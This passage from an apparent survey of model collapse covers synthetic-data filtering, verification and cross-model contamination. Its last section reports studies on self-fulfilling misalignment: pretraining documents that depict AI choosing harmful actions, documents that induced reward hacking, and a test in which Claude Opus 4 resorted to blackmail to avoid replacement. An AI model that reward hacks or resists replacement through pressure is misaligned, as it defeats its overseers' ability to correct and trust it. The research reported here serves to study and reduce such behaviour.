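Another test favored images that the classifier could identify confidently, whatever their class. Some classes were easier to recognize, so their shares grew. A filter for clarity can therefore change the subject matter of a corpus. When two thirds of the training data were real photographs, the class proportions stayed roughly even, and the average score still rose before leveling off.

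Adding real data does not protect a retraining loop from every kind of selection. In further CIFAR-10 experiments, *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) simulated people who deliberately made misleading choices. Adding a limited amount of real data brought the class mix closer to the real one but did not protect against the manipulation.

### When users come to prefer what models produce

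The theory above assumes that people's preferences stay the same. If people instead come to like each word in proportion to how often a model writes it, w(x) becomes proportional to p(x). Choosing familiar words then has the same effect as the perplexity filter described earlier, which is to reward predictability.

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studies a retraining loop in which users' preferences move partway toward the average features of each new model's output. When models train only on selected output, the loop can settle on any single item, and an item with a large enough early advantage takes over permanently. The outcome therefore depends on the starting point as well as people's original tastes.

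In the main image experiment, simulated users initially preferred airplanes. The airplane share rose from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds when all the training data was synthetic. When the users started with a preference for cats, cats became the dominant class instead. With 90% real data, the classes ended up close to even under either starting preference.

These runs are weak evidence for the effect of changing preferences. In each round, the users' preferences moved only 1% of the way toward the model's output, or at most 18% over the whole run. The initial preference for airplanes was probably enough to cause the takeover, as in the experiments of Ferbach and colleagues. Wei and colleagues also varied the speed of the preference change, and one class still took over.

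Their theorem guarantees a single endpoint if the synthetic share is small enough. With selection as strong as in the experiment, the share would have to be below about one part in ten billion. The stable runs used 10%, so the theorem does not cover them.

The choice of real data mattered as well as its amount. Wei and colleagues wanted each of four classes to stay above 8% of the output. An even mix of real photographs left those classes between 5.9% and 7.7%, even when it supplied half the training data. A mix weighted toward the four classes kept them between 8.4% and 11.3% while supplying only a third of the training data. It cost slightly more because the researchers had assigned higher prices to photographs of those classes.

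### Ranking and deduplication

Search engines and social platforms usually leave low-ranked text online, but widely seen text attracts more copies, quotations and links, so it can have a weight above 1. Developers add to this weight if they favor heavily linked sites. People may share a post because it surprises them, so popular text isn't necessarily predictable. The direction of this selection depends on whether popular texts tend to be likely or unlikely under the model that wrote them.

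Writing tools influence which forms people publish. Vanmassenhove cites research finding that automatic spell-checkers gave recognized spellings an advantage over their alternatives. A writer may remove an unusual form before anyone else reads it, so forms can be lost without any model training.

Deduplication reduces repetition. Keeping one copy of each text is equivalent to giving each occurrence of a text that appears c times a weight proportional to 1/c. Suppose a collection has 100 one-sentence posts that are identical except for the last word, which is "stove" in 50, "table" in 30 and "floor" in 20. Exact deduplication leaves one post for each word. The three words then have equal frequencies, which departs from the human frequencies but increases variety, raising the entropy from 1.03 to 1.10.

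In practice, deduplication mostly compares long passages or whole pages. Two articles that a model writes from the same prompt can have the same structure, arguments and stock phrases without sharing a long passage. Deduplication can therefore remove duplicates of a machine-written page posted on 50 sites but keep 50 different pages written in nearly the same style.

### Do quality filters favor machine text?

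A quality filter can change the synthetic share of a corpus, or favor some kinds of machine text over others. Suppose models wrote 20% of the tokens in a crawl. If a filter keeps 30% of the machine tokens and 20% of the human ones, the synthetic share rises to 27%. With the rates reversed, it falls to 14%. The ratio of the two rates shows whether the filter favors machine text overall.

Many filters judge quality indirectly. *AboutMe* (2024) examined ten quality and English-language filters. The model-based quality filters among them scored pages by their similarity to text that developers considered good, such as Wikipedia. A page written in a similar style can therefore pass even if its content is poor.

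Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, tested this weakness in the FineWeb-Edu classifier, which selects educational pages for training data. They reformatted documents in the style of Wikipedia, which would have changed the classifier's decision from exclude to admit for about 7% of them. The classifier would favor machine text if models write in that style more often than people do, which is plausible for chatbots that produce tidy explanatory prose. The 7% figure measures the effect of formatting, not the share of machine-written pages that pass the filter.

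Older evidence suggests that quality filters can instead select against machine text. *Generative Models are Unsupervised Predictors of Page Quality* (2020) used detectors of machine-written text to score half a billion web pages. Human evaluation confirmed that the detectors predicted language quality well, and better than a spam classifier did. Many of the low-scoring pages contained machine translation, mass-produced essays or text written for search engines, so a filter built on these scores would have disfavored the machine text of that time.

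The effect of filtering on machine text may have changed as models improved. He and Govindan's survey of websites found that some newer machine text was as hard for a detector's language model to predict as human text. A classifier that rejected earlier machine prose for its poor grammar could now accept newer prose that is grammatical.

None of these findings shows how often current filters keep current machine text relative to human text. Researchers could measure this by running pages of known authorship through the filters, with human and machine pages matched by topic and length. They could also compare the log-loss of accepted and rejected machine pages under the model that wrote them. A lower loss for accepted pages would show that a filter favored predictable text, even if it kept human and machine pages at equal rates.

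### Tests, proofs and other verification

A *verifier* accepts or rejects outputs by some standard of correctness. For example, tests can check generated code, and proof-checking software can examine each step of a mathematical argument. *Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues, 2024) studies when this kind of selection makes synthetic data useful.

In one experiment, researchers trained a transformer on 200,000 examples to calculate eigenvalues, numbers that describe how a matrix stretches space. They then used beam search to get several answers from it for each problem, and counted an answer as correct if its relative error was below 1%.

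| Answers considered | Accuracy of the likeliest answer | Accuracy of the best answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.2% | 20.2% |
| 5 | 19.7% | 34.9% |
| 50 | 19.2% | 60.4% |

The model often produced a correct answer, but its probabilities did not show which answer was correct. Searching harder for likely answers slightly reduced accuracy. A perplexity filter would therefore have selected for predictable answers here, but not for correct ones.

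Feng and colleagues next trained new models on the original model's answers to new matrices, with one answer per matrix. Without verification, even a model trained on 10 million examples was less accurate than the original, which had learned from 200,000. When a perfect verifier removed every wrong answer, accuracy nearly doubled.

Verification can help even if it is imperfect. In a simplified theory with two possible labels, let p be the fraction of generated labels that are wrong. Let φ be the chance that the verifier keeps a correct label and ψ the chance that it keeps a wrong one. With unlimited data, the next model becomes perfectly accurate if

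p < 1/(1 + ψ/φ)

This condition means that correct labels outnumber wrong ones after filtering. For φ = 0.9 and ψ = 0.3, the limit on the share of wrong labels is 0.75. If 70% of the generated labels are wrong, the correct labels that pass the filter make up 27% of the original collection, and the wrong ones make up 21%. Above the limit, the model learns the opposite of the true rule.

For the eigenvalue problem, verification began to improve on the original model when the right side of the condition reached about 0.65. A verifier at that point keeps every correct answer and about 54% of wrong ones. Feng and colleagues regard 0.65 as close to the theory's prediction, but the original model was wrong about 80% of the time, so the condition would require 0.80. This gap may arise because wrong eigenvalues vary, while all wrong labels in a two-label problem agree.

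Researchers also tested verification on news summaries. They trained a version of Llama-2-7B on an eighth of a set of 307,000 articles with human-written summaries, then had it summarize all the articles. They trained new models on selections of these summaries and scored each model by how many words its output shared with human summaries. Training on the eighth of the generated summaries that best matched the human ones produced a better model than training on the entire human-written set.

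Keeping the summaries that were most predictable to Llama-2 itself produced a better model than the original. Selecting with the stronger Llama-3 did no better than selecting at random. Feng and colleagues suggest that Llama-2 selected examples that were easy to learn. The selection also covered articles that were not in the original training set, so the new model had additional information. The researchers tested only one round and did not measure how varied the summaries were.

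### Correctness and variety

If a pass-or-fail verifier is perfect and the data is unlimited, filtering changes the model only in the first round. After that, the model writes only text that passes, so further filtering has no effect. In the three-word example, if the verifier rejects "table" and accepts the other words, "stove" and "floor" have probabilities of 0.71 and 0.29 in every later generation. By contrast, keeping only the top-ranked tenth of answers in each round continues to narrow their range, even when every answer is correct.

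An imperfect verifier can improve the corpus over several rounds. With φ = 0.9, ψ = 0.3 and a model that is initially right 30% of the time, the correct share rises to 56%, 79% and 92% over three generations if each model matches its filtered corpus. This calculation assumes that the verifier's mistakes are random. If some wrong answers always pass, they pass more often than correct answers and become more common. In an extreme example, Shafayat and colleagues rewarded a model for agreement, and it ended up giving every question the same answer.

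Riis distinguishes *descriptive* publication, which applies no quality standard, from *normative* publication, which scores or checks text before publishing it. Suppose people repeatedly write the pattern 0011. Given only the previous token, the next is equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the previous two tokens determine it. A model that uses only the previous token therefore writes a random sequence. If people publish its output unchecked, the pattern disappears, and the lowest possible log-loss for a model that uses more tokens rises from 0 to 0.693 nats (one bit) per token. The pattern survives if they publish only sequences that follow it.

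In this example, checking makes the corpus more predictable by preserving a real regularity, so low loss does not always mean that the corpus has lost variety or information.

Riis proves that fixed points under descriptive publication contain no structure beyond what the short-context model can reproduce. Normative publication can preserve such structure if its standard requires it. He compared the two in a simulation with five possible tokens, where the short-context agents predicted each token from the previous two. Under descriptive publication, the gap between the corpus's five-token sequences and those the short-context model would produce fell below 10⁻⁵ bits by generation 40. Under normative publication, it settled at 2.57 bits, out of a theoretical maximum of 4.64.

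The simulation illustrates the theorem but doesn't independently test how well checking works. In the normative run, 80% of each new corpus came directly from a fixed target that already contained the longer patterns, so a gap was almost certain to remain. A real verifier has to recognize good text among what models produce, which is much harder than supplying good text directly.

Riis also ran a simulation with Conan Doyle's fiction, in which a filter favored words that let the model continue for at least five more steps without falling back on shorter contexts. The filter helped the model use its full context for longer, but the text became more repetitive. The filter selected for the ability to continue, and staying within familiar sequences was the most reliable way to do that.

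Even accurate verification can remove useful material. A proof checker accepts the finished proof, and a programmer publishes the version of the code that passes its tests. Riis points out that this selection helps later models imitate finished work but can deprive them of examples of how to search for a solution. Failed attempts show which approaches do not work and how someone discovered that, but a corpus filtered for correct results may contain very few of them.

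## Training on the output of other models

Model-written text on the web comes from many models, so most models train on their competitors' output as well as their own. *Cross-model contamination* is the presence of one model's output in another model's training corpus. It can teach a model things that the rest of its data lacks, and it tends to make models more alike. That similarity does not by itself mean that their text is easier to predict.

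### Why another model's text is not neutral

Training a model on its own samples at temperature 1 produces no average push on its parameters, but training it on samples from a different model usually does. If the other model gives a token probability q and the model in training gives it p, the average push on that token's logit is q − p, which is zero only when the two probabilities are equal. Suppose the model in training gives "stove", "table" and "floor" probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the other model gives them 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. The average pushes on their logits are then −0.2, +0.2 and 0.

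In a mixed corpus, the pushes add up. If people write a share h of the text, another model writes a share r, and the model in training wrote the rest, then

average push = h(P − p) + r(q − p)

where P is the human frequency. With h = 0.5, r = 0.3, P = 0.7 and q = 0.9, the pushes balance when p is 0.775. The remaining 20% of the corpus, the model's own text, does not affect this balance. The synthetic share α is therefore not enough to predict how a corpus will change a model.

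Training on another model's text has the most effect where the two models differ. They may differ little on common material, because developers use many of the same sources. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each other's outputs?* (Vu, Reeves and Wenger, 2026) lists the published training data of well-known models and shows that the GPT, Llama and PaLM families all used Wikipedia and collections of books. Private data and later tuning create larger differences, and generated text can pass some of these on to the model trained on it, including traits that a reader would not notice.

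### Two models with different human data

Suppose two developers have different private collections of human text. A certain form of words appears in 90% of the relevant places in the first collection and 10% in the second, and each developer's first model learns its own collection exactly. For later generations, each developer uses 60% private text and 40% text from a pool to which both models contribute equally. The first model's next probability is

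0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × (average of the two models' probabilities)

The average is 0.5, so the first model moves to 0.74 and the second to 0.26. Their average is still 0.5, so further retraining changes nothing. The gap between them has fallen from 0.8 to 0.48.

| For either model | Before the exchange | After |
|---|---|---|
| Log-loss on its own developer's human text | 0.325 | 0.406 |
| Log-loss on the other developer's human text | 2.083 | 1.242 |
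| Entropy of the model's own output | 0.325 | 0.573 |

Each model becomes slightly worse at predicting its own developer's text and much better at predicting the other's. The models have become more alike, but their text has not become more predictable. The wording still appears in half of the pooled text, so the lowest possible loss is still 0.693 for a reader who cannot tell which model wrote a page. For a reader who can, it has risen from 0.325 to 0.573.

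If the first model writes three quarters of the pool, the two models settle at 0.82 and 0.34. The gap is again 0.48, so the unequal shares move both models toward the larger publisher but don't bring them closer together. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen, 2026) finds a similar pattern in a model of writers who adapt to a shared assistant. If all the writers conform equally strongly, retraining the assistant on their text changes the style they move toward but not how much they differ in the end.

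### Language models that learn from each other

Vu and colleagues study a more general version of this exchange with three kinds of data. Public data is human text available to every developer, and private data is human text available to only one. Generated data is a pool to which all the latest models contribute equally. Each developer reuses the same human data in every generation and adds the latest generated pool, which makes up a share α of the training data. A second setting, β, is the private share of the human data. (The paper's prose calls β the public share, but its equations and results treat it as the private share.)

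Their theory uses linear regression. If θ is a list of all the models' parameters, then

next θ = H + Qθ + noise

H is the contribution of the human data, and the matrix Q describes how strongly each model's current parameters affect every model's next ones. In the two-model example, every entry of Q is 0.2, because each model writes half of the 40%. Equations of this form describe a *linear dynamical system*, which settles if repeated multiplication by Q shrinks every difference toward zero. Vu and colleagues prove that this happens for any α below 1 if the generated examples cover the same kinds of input as the private ones. At α = 1, the variance of the parameters grows in every generation.

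They also prove that exchanging generated data can fill gaps in a developer's own data. If a developer has no examples that reveal the effect of some feature, its first model will get that effect wrong, but its later models can learn it from the output of another developer's model. If the developers' combined data covers every feature and the system converges, the average error of every model goes to zero.

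This result assumes that everyone's data follows the same true rule. In the two-model example, the developers' data disagreed, and the exchange produced compromises that matched neither collection. Training on other models' output clearly helps a model when that output contains facts the model lacks, but not when it is written in a different and equally valid way.

Vu and colleagues tested the exchange by fine-tuning two copies each of three small language models, OPT-350M and the 1-billion- and 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2. One copy specialized in science questions and the other in grade-school mathematics, and both also trained on public text from books. In each generation, each copy trained for 100 steps on a dataset of 12,500 examples. The table gives log-loss on human-written test questions when half of the human data was private. The OPT models trained for 15 generations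 and the 3-billion-parameter Llama models for eight.

| Base model | Test | Start | No generated text | Half generated | All generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-350M | Science model on science | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.5 |
| OPT-350M | Mathematics model on mathematics | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| OPT-350M | Science model on mathematics | 3.1 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| OPT-350M | Mathematics model on science | 5.1 | 5.1 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
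| Llama 3.2 3B | Science model on science | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Mathematics model on mathematics | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Science model on mathematics | 1.8 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Mathematics model on science | 3.5 | 3.8 | 2.6 | 2.7 |

When half the training text was generated, each model kept its own skill and acquired most of the other's, although it never saw the other's private data directly. The 1-billion-parameter Llama models showed the same pattern over 15 generations. The setup favored this result because each model contributed answers to questions from its own private dataset, so its contributions were mainly in its own specialty. With real users, this would not be guaranteed.

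Generated text also reduced forgetting. When developers stopped reusing private data after the first round, the smaller Llama science model's loss on science rose from 2.8 to 4.5 if it trained only on books, but only to 3.2 if half the data was generated.

Vu and colleagues conclude that equal shares work best, with α and β both at 0.5. Their results support a moderate α but do not establish the best β. With α at 0.5, the smaller Llama models' losses on all four tests were about 0.1 lower when all their human data was private than when only half was. This difference is small, and because the tests covered only the private specialties, public text was unlikely to lower the losses.

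The researchers also trained three models together, adding one that specialized in another set of school questions. Own-task losses generally stayed stable at α = 0.5 while losses on the other tasks fell. But the third of the smaller Llama models did better on its own task with more generated text. Its loss rose from 2.3 to 2.8 with no generated text, but only to 2.6 at α = 0.5 and 2.5 at α = 1. One likely reason is that its task overlapped with another model's. In an earlier version of the study, *What happens when generative AI models train recursively*, Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2025) note that both tasks are based on science and that learning one helped with the other.

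Vu and colleagues measured how alike the models had become by computing the cosine similarity between embeddings of the two smaller Llama models' outputs. A cosine similarity of 1 means that two embeddings point in the same direction.

| Prompts | Start | No generated text | Half generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| Mathematics questions | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
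| Book passages | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.64 |

Similarity on the book passages rose even without any exchange, because both models kept training on the same books. Part of the rise on the other prompts could reflect learning, since two models that both answer correctly will give similar answers. Embedding similarity does not distinguish learning from a loss of variety.

### Do more models slow collapse?

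In *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, Hodel and West (2025) asked whether one model or several would better preserve a fixed body of text. They split 800,000 tokens of Wikipedia text at random among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small language model. Each copy trained on its part and wrote new text. The researchers then pooled and shuffled all the output, divided it equally among the copies, and continued training them. They repeated this for ten rounds.

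They describe each group by its *Hill–Shannon diversity*, a measure from ecology:

exp(−Σ w ln w)

where w is each model's share of the group. For equal shares, this is simply the number of models. If one of four models had a 70% share and the others 10% each, it would be about 2.6. The measure depends only on shares, so sixteen nearly identical models would still score 16.

Hodel and West judged each group by its average perplexity on human-written test text, where lower is better. The best number of models depended on how many rounds they counted:

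| Base model | One model was best over | Best number over ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | The first two rounds | 4 |
| OPT-125M | The first three rounds | 4 |
| OPT-350M | – | 16 |

A single model started well, since it had all the data, but deteriorated quickly, while the sixteen-model group started badly and improved. Replacing 10% of the generated text with human text in each round narrowed the differences but had little effect on which group size was best.

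This benefit must come from how neural networks train or generate text, because drift alone would not produce it. If each model only learned the word frequencies in its part of the pool, the next pool would have almost the same average frequencies and random error however many models shared the work. The benefit may arise because each of sixteen models trains on a sixteenth of the degraded text, and so takes fewer harmful training steps per round.

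Hodel and West accept this as part of the explanation. They also argue that a model gets more information from another model's text than from its own. In follow-up tests, they found that neither the amount of training data nor overfitting fully explained the results. Still, the main experiment changed the number of models and the data per model together, so it does not isolate the effect of diversity.

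Wang (2026), in *Epidemiology of Model Collapse*, varied the number of GPT-2 models that generated a fixed amount of text. When the training text was entirely synthetic, using several sources lowered perplexity by about two points, which was barely statistically significant (one-sided p = 0.047). The effect disappeared when half the text was human. This suggests that the synthetic share matters more than the number of sources, and that the amount of training per model may explain much of the larger benefit that Hodel and West found.

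### When joint retraining settles and when it cycles

*Multiplayer performative prediction* extends the framework of stable and optimal models to several learners, where each learner's data depends on all the models in use. A set of models is jointly stable if retraining each on the data that result from using them all would leave every model unchanged.

The convergence argument of Perdomo and colleagues also applies to a group of models trained on each other's output. For each model, one can bound how far its retrained parameters would move in response to a one-unit change in each model in the group, including itself. If the bounds for each model sum to less than 1, the largest difference between the models in any two runs shrinks with each generation, so joint retraining converges to a single stable set of models.

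If models learn perfectly from unlimited text sampled at temperature 1, the corresponding limits on their probabilities add up, for each model, to the synthetic share of its training text. Joint retraining therefore settles whenever every developer keeps a fixed share of human text from an unchanging source, no matter which models' output each one trains on.

Without human text, the models can cycle. Suppose one model gives "stove" a probability of 0.9, another gives it 0.1, and each retrains only on the other's latest output. They swap probabilities every generation. If 10% of each corpus is human text, the swings shrink by 10% per generation and eventually die out. The cycle also requires the models to retrain at the same time. If the first retrains before the second, it moves to 0.1, and the second then learns 0.1 from it, so both stay there.

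Cycles can also arise if one side reacts against the other. Suppose each new model deviates from a neutral style by 80% of the writers' previous deviation, while the writers overreact to the previous model by deviating 1.25 times as far in the opposite direction. If the model starts 0.1 above neutral and the writers start at neutral, both deviations repeat every four generations. A weaker reaction would make the cycle die out, and a stronger one would make it grow. Mixing published text does not by itself cause this overreaction.

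*Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (Wei, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) extends the analysis to models that do not fit their data perfectly. It represents the models as a network with a weighted arrow from each model to every model that trains on its output. Each model has an *amplification factor*, an upper bound on how strongly its retraining responds to changes in the text it receives. The factor grows with the synthetic share and with the sensitivity of the model's training to other models' parameters, and shrinks when the human data produces a more sharply curved loss.

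Their theorem uses a matrix whose entries are these factors multiplied by the arrow weights. If repeated multiplication by the matrix shrinks every change to zero, joint retraining returns to the stable point after a small disturbance. For example, suppose two models each receive all their synthetic text from the other, with amplification factors of 2 and 0.3. A change doubles at the first model and falls to 30% at the second, so 60% of it remains after a full trip around the loop. The pair is stable, although the first model would fail the condition if it received only its own output.

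The theorem assumes that a stable point exists, that the loss is bowl-shaped near it, that data is unlimited, and that the human data is not too different from the text each model receives. It guarantees convergence only if the models start near the stable point, and failure to meet its condition does not prove that they will cycle.

Wei and colleagues tested four networks of image generators. Image quality fell in every network as the synthetic share rose, but neither the network's layout nor the overall strength of its connections predicted how much it fell. Networks with shorter loops sometimes did better on photographs and worse on simpler artificial data. The researchers did not know where the stable points were, so these tests agree with the theory only in general terms.

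### How connections make models alike

The same study limits how different models can remain once they settle. It measures diversity by the variance of the models' average outputs. If influence is equal in both directions, every model uses the same ratio λ of synthetic to human data, and the models reproduce their training mixtures accurately, then

output diversity ≤ human-data diversity / (1 + λμ)²

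Here μ is the *algebraic connectivity* of the network, which is small when few connections link one part to another. In the two-model example, λ is 2/3 and μ is 1. Diversity can then be at most 36% of its original value and the gap at most 0.48, which is exactly where the models settle. If 95% of each model's synthetic text were its own and 5% came from the other, μ would be 0.1 and the gap would stay at 0.75. Groups of models that rarely train on one another's text can therefore remain different even if α is high.

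The general bound, for networks with one-way influence, is much weaker. It is always at least twice the diversity of the human data, so it does not prove that models become more alike, and sometimes they become less alike. Suppose one of ten models always uses a phrase and the other nine never do. If four of the nine begin to take half their text from the first, their probability of using the phrase rises to 0.5, and the variance across all ten models rises from 0.09 to 0.11.

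### An epidemic model of contamination

Wang also models cross-model contamination as a disease that spreads between two populations, corpora and models. A corpus becomes "infected" when its synthetic share is high enough to reduce quality measurably, and a model becomes infected by training on such a corpus. Filtering cures corpora, and retraining on clean data cures models, but both can become infected again.

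The *basic reproduction number*, R₀, determines whether contamination persists. In this model, it is

R₀ = √[(s₁ × s₂) / (r₁ × r₂)]

where s₁ is the rate of spread from models to corpora and s₂ the rate from corpora to models. The rates r₁ and r₂ combine recovery and replacement for corpora and models respectively. Contamination dies out if R₀ is below 1 and persists if it is above 1. In Wang's main scenario, the monthly rates are 0.216 and 0.340 for spread, and 0.119 and 0.090 for recovery and replacement, so R₀ is 2.62. His optimistic and pessimistic scenarios give 1.10 and 6.63.

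These figures are illustrative rather than measured. The rate of spread to corpora comes from six data points on how common AI text is. The recovery rate assumes that detectors catch about 85% of machine text and that about 12% of platforms use them. Wang finds that detection and removal have the largest influence on R₀, but with the other rates in the main scenario unchanged, the monthly rate of cleaning corpora would have to rise about eightfold, from 0.10 to 0.80.

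The equations also assume that every model is equally exposed to every corpus. In a simulated network, they worked well when connections were dense but less well when exposure was uneven. More importantly, the equations treat infection as a yes-or-no condition, although the damage varies with the amount of human text and how much the synthetic text differs from it. In these equations, an R₀ above 1 means only that contamination persists, not that quality keeps falling or text becomes more predictable.

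### Steering when several models share the corpus

Competition weakens a model's reward for making the corpus easier to predict. If K models write equal parts of a share α of the corpus, each writes only α/K of the corpus. Vu and colleagues also give each model a weight of α/K, but they do not study incentives.

In the kettle example, people write "stove" 70% of the time. Suppose models write half of the corpus at temperature 1, and all but one of them give "stove" the human probability. The table shows the probability of "stove" that would minimize the remaining model's loss on the next corpus, and how much its loss and that of each of the other models would fall.

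| Equal models | Share written by each | Best probability for one that steers | Its gain | Each rival's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.90 | 0.066 | – |
| 2 | 25% | 0.77 | 0.008 | 0.015 |
| 5 | 10% | 0.72 | 0.0009 | 0.0018 |
| 10 | 5% | 0.71 | 0.0002 | 0.0004 |

With five or more models, doubling their number cuts the gain to about a quarter of its size. A rival that stays accurate gains about twice as much as the model that steers, so a developer who compared the two models on this shared corpus would prefer the rival.

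If training accounted for the effect of each model's own text, the models could reach a *Nash equilibrium*, in which no model's loss would fall if it alone changed. With five models, each would then give "stove" a probability of about 0.74 and have a log-loss of 0.594. Raising all five probabilities to 0.90 together would lower the loss to 0.545. Ordinary retraining ignores these effects and returns all five to 0.70, with a loss of 0.611.

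Models can also shift the corpus together without any such reward. If every company's users sample at a low temperature, the models all shift the text in the same direction, and the effect is as large as if one model had written all the synthetic text. Similar changes across many models are therefore weak evidence of steering.

Real models have unequal shares. Vu and colleagues cite estimates of monthly users from January 2025 that give ChatGPT 340 million, Google's Gemini 80 million, Microsoft Copilot 11 million and Claude 2 million. These figures are equivalent to about 1.9 equally popular systems under the Hill–Shannon measure. User numbers are a rough guide to how much of each model's text reaches the web, and the market has changed since then. The effective number of models can also be smaller in a specialized subject, where one model may write most of the machine text even if it writes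 little of the whole corpus.

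## How statements and traits in generated text shape later models

A model trained on text that describes how AI systems behave may come to behave that way. In the harmful case, called *self-fulfilling misalignment*, text about AI systems that deceive people or resist shutdown makes a later model more likely to do the same. A model can also pass on a trait to a later model through text that never mentions the trait, such as lists of numbers.

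### Why a prophecy that comes true earns no reward

Suppose a model writes "AI assistants resist shutdown" and a later model trains on the sentence. If the later model then resists shutdown, the earlier model is not rewarded for having written the sentence, because its training ended before the later model existed. The sentence would have the same effect on the later model if a person had written it.

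The expectation that models will misbehave could still sustain itself, because people write about what models do. If an extra 10 percentage points of misbehavior in one generation led to enough new text to cause an extra 3 points in the next, a chance rise of 10 points would shrink to 3 points, then 0.9. The rise would last only if each generation passed on all of it. Researchers have measured how text affects behavior, but they can still only guess how much new text the behavior would produce.

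In 2025, Alexander Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, warned that a model may be more likely to develop bad goals if much of its training text contains predictions that powerful AI will have them. During pretraining, a model learns what to expect from many kinds of speaker, including AI systems, and it may draw on those expectations when a developer later tells it that it is an AI assistant. His proposed remedies include removing text that contains such predictions and adding more text about well-behaved AI. He nonetheless calls the problem "pretty hypothetical" in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*.

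A reader commenting on Turner's post, *Self fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI*, suggested fine-tuning a small model on gloomy documents about AI. Someone replied that similar evidence already existed, and that scattering such text through pretraining data would be a more interesting test.

### Pretraining on text about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran this kind of test on four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model. Each version trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens chosen mostly for quality or length. One version kept the natural mix of text about AI. For another, a blocklist removed most of that text, including stories about evil machines. The last two kept the natural mix and added synthetic documents, about 1% of the tokens, in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices. The systems chose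 harmful actions in one version's documents and good actions in the other's.

Each of 4,174 test questions described a scenario and offered one aligned and one misaligned action. The added documents covered scenarios like those in 2,671 of the questions, but not in the other 1,503. The table shows how often each version chose the misaligned action before any post-training.

| Pretraining data | Scenarios the added documents covered | Other scenarios |
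|---|---|---|
| Natural mix | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned documents added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned documents added | 9% | 6% |

The misaligned documents raised the rate by only six points, from 45% to 51%, and only in scenarios they covered. There were an average of 2,780 of these documents for each covered question, so the model may have learned what AI systems do in those scenarios without acquiring a general tendency. Guessing would produce 50%, so neither rate shows a clear preference.

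Removing text about AI lowered the rate in both columns, which is better evidence that ordinary web text contributes to misalignment. But the blocklist also removed neutral and favorable text about AI, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of gloomy predictions. The aligned documents had by far the largest effect, which carried over to scenarios the documents did not cover. Tice and colleagues did not repeat the runs with different random seeds because pretraining is expensive.

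They then gave all four versions the same post-training, with 2.15 million example conversations followed by 270,000 comparisons between better and worse answers. On the covered scenarios, when instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the natural-mix version still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the version with aligned documents. The version with misaligned documents also chose it less often than the natural-mix version, perhaps because bad behavior is easier to train out of a model that has learned to represent it.

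Timing also affected the rate. Without that instruction, the rate after post-training was 13.2% when the aligned documents had been present throughout pretraining, and 15.2% when they appeared only in a short extra stage at the end, which used about a tenth as much synthetic text. Misaligned documents added late could cause an increase that remained after post-training. The aligned documents also lowered the average score on seven capability tests by two to four points.

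### Can later training override the corpus?

The AI Futures Project, which publishes scenarios about advanced AI, faced the complaint that its stories might cause the behavior it warned about. Its reply, *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, argues that post-training matters much more than pretraining. For example, Anthropic's Claude mostly behaves like the assistant its developers trained it to be and seems to share their interest in animal welfare, although most web text comes from people who care less about the subject. The group also expects reinforcement learning on difficult problems to take up a growing share of training and to shape models' goals more than stories do.

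Its main empirical example is an Anthropic experiment in which researchers trained Claude on invented documents about its own behavior. One set claimed that Claude constantly *reward hacks*, meaning it exploits flaws in how a task is scored, and the other claimed it never does. The first set made reward hacking more common, but every kind of later training that addressed the model's behavior sharply reduced reward hacking. The researchers also used fine-tuning, which gives the documents more influence than they would have in the middle of a pretraining corpus.

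The results of Tice and colleagues fit only part of this reply. The 25-point gap after post-training is evidence that pretraining is more than a minor influence. But their post-training did not include reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, and its safety examples mostly concerned misuse by people, not deception or power-seeking by the model. The experiment therefore can't show whether heavier, better-targeted training would have closed the gap.

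The AI Futures Project also argues that if the effect is real, developers should use it by giving models a million stories about well-behaved AI. Tice and colleagues tried something very similar with about 7.5 million documents, and it worked. Developers have less control over the rest of the corpus, though a single essay is a tiny part of it.

In a test scenario, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail to avoid being replaced. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributes this mainly to "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", and The Next Web (2026) gives the same account. The news site Silicon Canals had presented the explanation as proven, but corrected its article in October 2026 to call it the researchers' preferred hypothesis. The correction is right, because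 a model's similarity to characters in its training data does not show which text caused its behavior.

Silicon Canals also repeats Anthropic's caveat that later models' pretraining data may have included descriptions of the blackmail test. If so, a newer model's low blackmail rate could partly reflect familiarity with the test. Published research can therefore change later models' test results even if it doesn't change their behavior elsewhere.

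Text can also change what a model learns from its other training. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes another Anthropic study, in which learning to reward hack led a model to misbehave on unrelated tasks. Training on documents that broke the association between reward hacking and bad character eliminated the wider misbehavior.

### Models that name the wrong maker

Chatbots often name the company that made them when they introduce themselves, and some of these introductions end up in other companies' training data. *Just Ask* (2026) found that 11 of 41 models claimed to come from a company other than their developer. Five claimed to be from OpenAI, four from DeepSeek and four from Anthropic, with some models making more than one claim. In *STEMMA* (2026), which used adversarial prompts to test whether models keep a consistent identity, most false claims named Anthropic, OpenAI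 or Google.

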